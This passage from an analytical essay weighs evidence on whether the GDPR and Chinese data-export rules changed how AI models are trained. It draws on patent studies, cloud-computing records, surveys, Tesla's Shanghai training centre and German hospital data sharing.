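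In the most relevant study, *Data-Biased Innovation* (2024), Frey, Presidente and Andres classified AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries, filed between 2010 and 2021, by how much data the technology needs. They then compared applicants who were more exposed to EU markets with those who were less exposed, before and after the GDPR. The more exposed applicants increased their data-saving patents and reduced their data-intensive ones, and most of the effect came from firms based in the EU. AI invention as a whole, however, had moved towards methods that need more data during the 2010s.

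Martin and von Grafenstein report an effect on EU companies of a 1.6% rise in data-saving patents and a 1.5% fall in data-intensive ones. Total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1%. A blog post, *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, quotes them as writing "percentage points" for the first two figures. If 20 of every 100 AI patents save data, a rise of 1.6% brings the number to 20.3 and a rise of 1.6 percentage points brings it to 21.6, so the effect is small either way. Percentage points seem more likely because, although the post gets the general trend of the 2010s backwards, this part is a direct quotation.

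This study is the best available evidence that the GDPR changed the direction of AI research, and its data-saving class comes close to source-free learning. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the class includes transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task or dataset for another. Source-free adaptation is a form of transfer learning, so a patent for it could fall into this class, but so could a patent for conventional domain adaptation, which needs all the source data. The study therefore cannot separate the two. Its data also end in 2021, a year after SHOT, and many university researchers publish their methods without patenting them.

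*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors 2025), a student thesis at Lund University, found no such shift. It compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those from Canada and Israel between 2011 and 2021. Neither the total number of patents nor the share in data-saving fields changed by a statistically significant amount. This does not refute Frey and colleagues, because three countries may provide too few patents to detect an effect of one or two per cent. But it does show that the shift is not large enough to appear in every comparison.

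### How firms' use of data changed

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studied firms' data storage and computing using monthly records from a large cloud-computing provider, covering more than 100,000 firms between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than comparable US firms, adjusting for earlier differences between the two groups.

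Demirer and colleagues then estimated a model in which firms combine data and computing to produce information. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm replaces one with the other, was between 0.34 and 0.44. At 0.4, if data become 10% more expensive relative to computing, a firm uses only about 4% less data per unit of computing. The model implies that the GDPR made storing data 20% more costly. The estimated rise in total production costs was only 0.1% to 0.5%, because data are a small part of most firms' expenses.

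This result is some evidence against the fifth premise. Source-free adaptation uses a better training method and some extra computing in place of data. If many firms had responded to the GDPR by adopting it, they would have used less data and more computing. The firms in this study reduced both, because data and computing work best together. However, the records do not show what the firms were computing, so a few could have switched to source-free methods unnoticed.

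Martin and von Grafenstein do not accept Demirer and colleagues' study as evidence of a GDPR effect. They object that the law regulates computing with personal data as well as storing it, so there is no reason to think it made storage more expensive relative to computing. Manufacturers showed the largest drop, 40% in storage and 32% in computing, although they probably hold less personal data than software and service companies. American investment in AI also took off from 2018 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the gap. Demirer and colleagues checked that firms switching to other cloud providers, price differences and website changes did not explain their results, but these checks do not cover the AI boom. The objection about manufacturers is particularly strong, and the 26% should not be treated as a measure of the law's effect.

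Surveys are more direct evidence, but less precise. In surveys by Bitkom, a German digital-industry association, 52% of companies said in 2024 that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, and about half of those said it made it harder to train models with enough data. Asked a similar question by the economic institute ZEW, 24% of German firms in the information economy said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. The gap between the two results suggests that the answers depend a good deal on who asks and whom they ask. Neither survey shows what the companies did instead.

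Research partnerships are closer to the case of the two hospitals, because they depend on sharing data between organisations. A brief in UCLA Anderson Review on a study by Kang and Kao reports that small firms formed considerably fewer drug-development partnerships after the GDPR, while large firms formed slightly fewer. If regulation pushed organisations towards sharing models, some of these partnerships might have continued with models in place of data, but the brief reports only the decline.

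The GDPR has created demand for at least one technology. Martin and von Grafenstein trace the growth of compliance software, which records consent and tracks where personal data go, directly to the regulation. Several start-ups in this field, most of them American, reached valuations above $1 billion. Their review also covers techniques for analysing data without exposing them, such as differential privacy and synthetic data, and finds that companies have struggled to sell any of these except synthetic data. It does not mention source-free adaptation. None of these studies counts source-free methods or their users, so they cannot show whether the GDPR increased the number of either.

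### Tesla's training centre in Shanghai

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is the clearest public example of data law changing how a company trains its models. On a call with investors in January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China did not allow the company to send its training video abroad, and that the US government did not let it train the system in China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits the computing power available there. In the meantime, Musk said, Tesla was using internet videos of Chinese streets and simulation.

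Tesla later moved the training to China, where the data is stored. TechNode's *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue* (2026) says that the company keeps its Chinese data in a Shanghai data centre and that an AI training centre in the city's Lingang district began operating in February 2026. According to a company insider, rumours in August that Tesla had emptied the data centre and withdrawn the team were false. Liu (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *特斯拉上海数据中心“人去楼空”，相关对接团队全部撤离*, adds that Tesla vice-president Tao Lin said in February that the company was still adapting the system to China and had not yet released the full version there. Neither report explains how the training centre is consistent with the US limits that Musk described.

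The law affected Tesla's plans much more clearly than it affected benchmark experiments. But the case differs from the argument in source-free papers in two ways. Chinese street video with faces or number plates is "important data", so the concern is at least partly national security rather than privacy. And the data that could not leave China were the target data, not the source data. If Tesla's existing system was the source model, it was trained largely on videos from other countries, which the Chinese export rules do not cover.

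Whether Tesla now uses a source-free method depends on what it trains on in Lingang. If it copies its existing model there and trains it further on Chinese video alone, the method is source-free learning, though not necessarily source-free adaptation, since Tesla may have labels for the Chinese video. If it also brings in video from other countries, the method is conventional. Public reports do not say which it does. Either method could comply with Chinese law, so the law explains where the training takes place but does not determine the method.

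### Hospitals and factories

The published examples for hospitals and factories, such as Kim and colleagues' tuberculosis detector and Wu and colleagues' bearing classifier, are experiments. The Xerox patent application shows that the company thought the idea might be worth money, but it doesn't show that a customer ever used it.

The obstacle described in source-free papers is easiest to find in hospitals. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise a study of a large German university hospital whose researchers were keen to share clinical data and faced political pressure to do so. They shared very little, because compliance was too complex and data minimisation had removed much of what made the data useful. A Nordic research group in rheumatology concluded that it had spent more time on GDPR compliance than on its research. Neither account describes researchers sharing models instead.

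Other research in the review suggests that effects blamed on the GDPR sometimes come from other laws. A study of Finnish research with medical registries compared the periods before and after the GDPR and Finland's 2020 law on the secondary use of health data. Only the Finnish law had a negative effect on the research. Hospital A may likewise have been restricted by the German ban on passing on reused patient data rather than by the GDPR.
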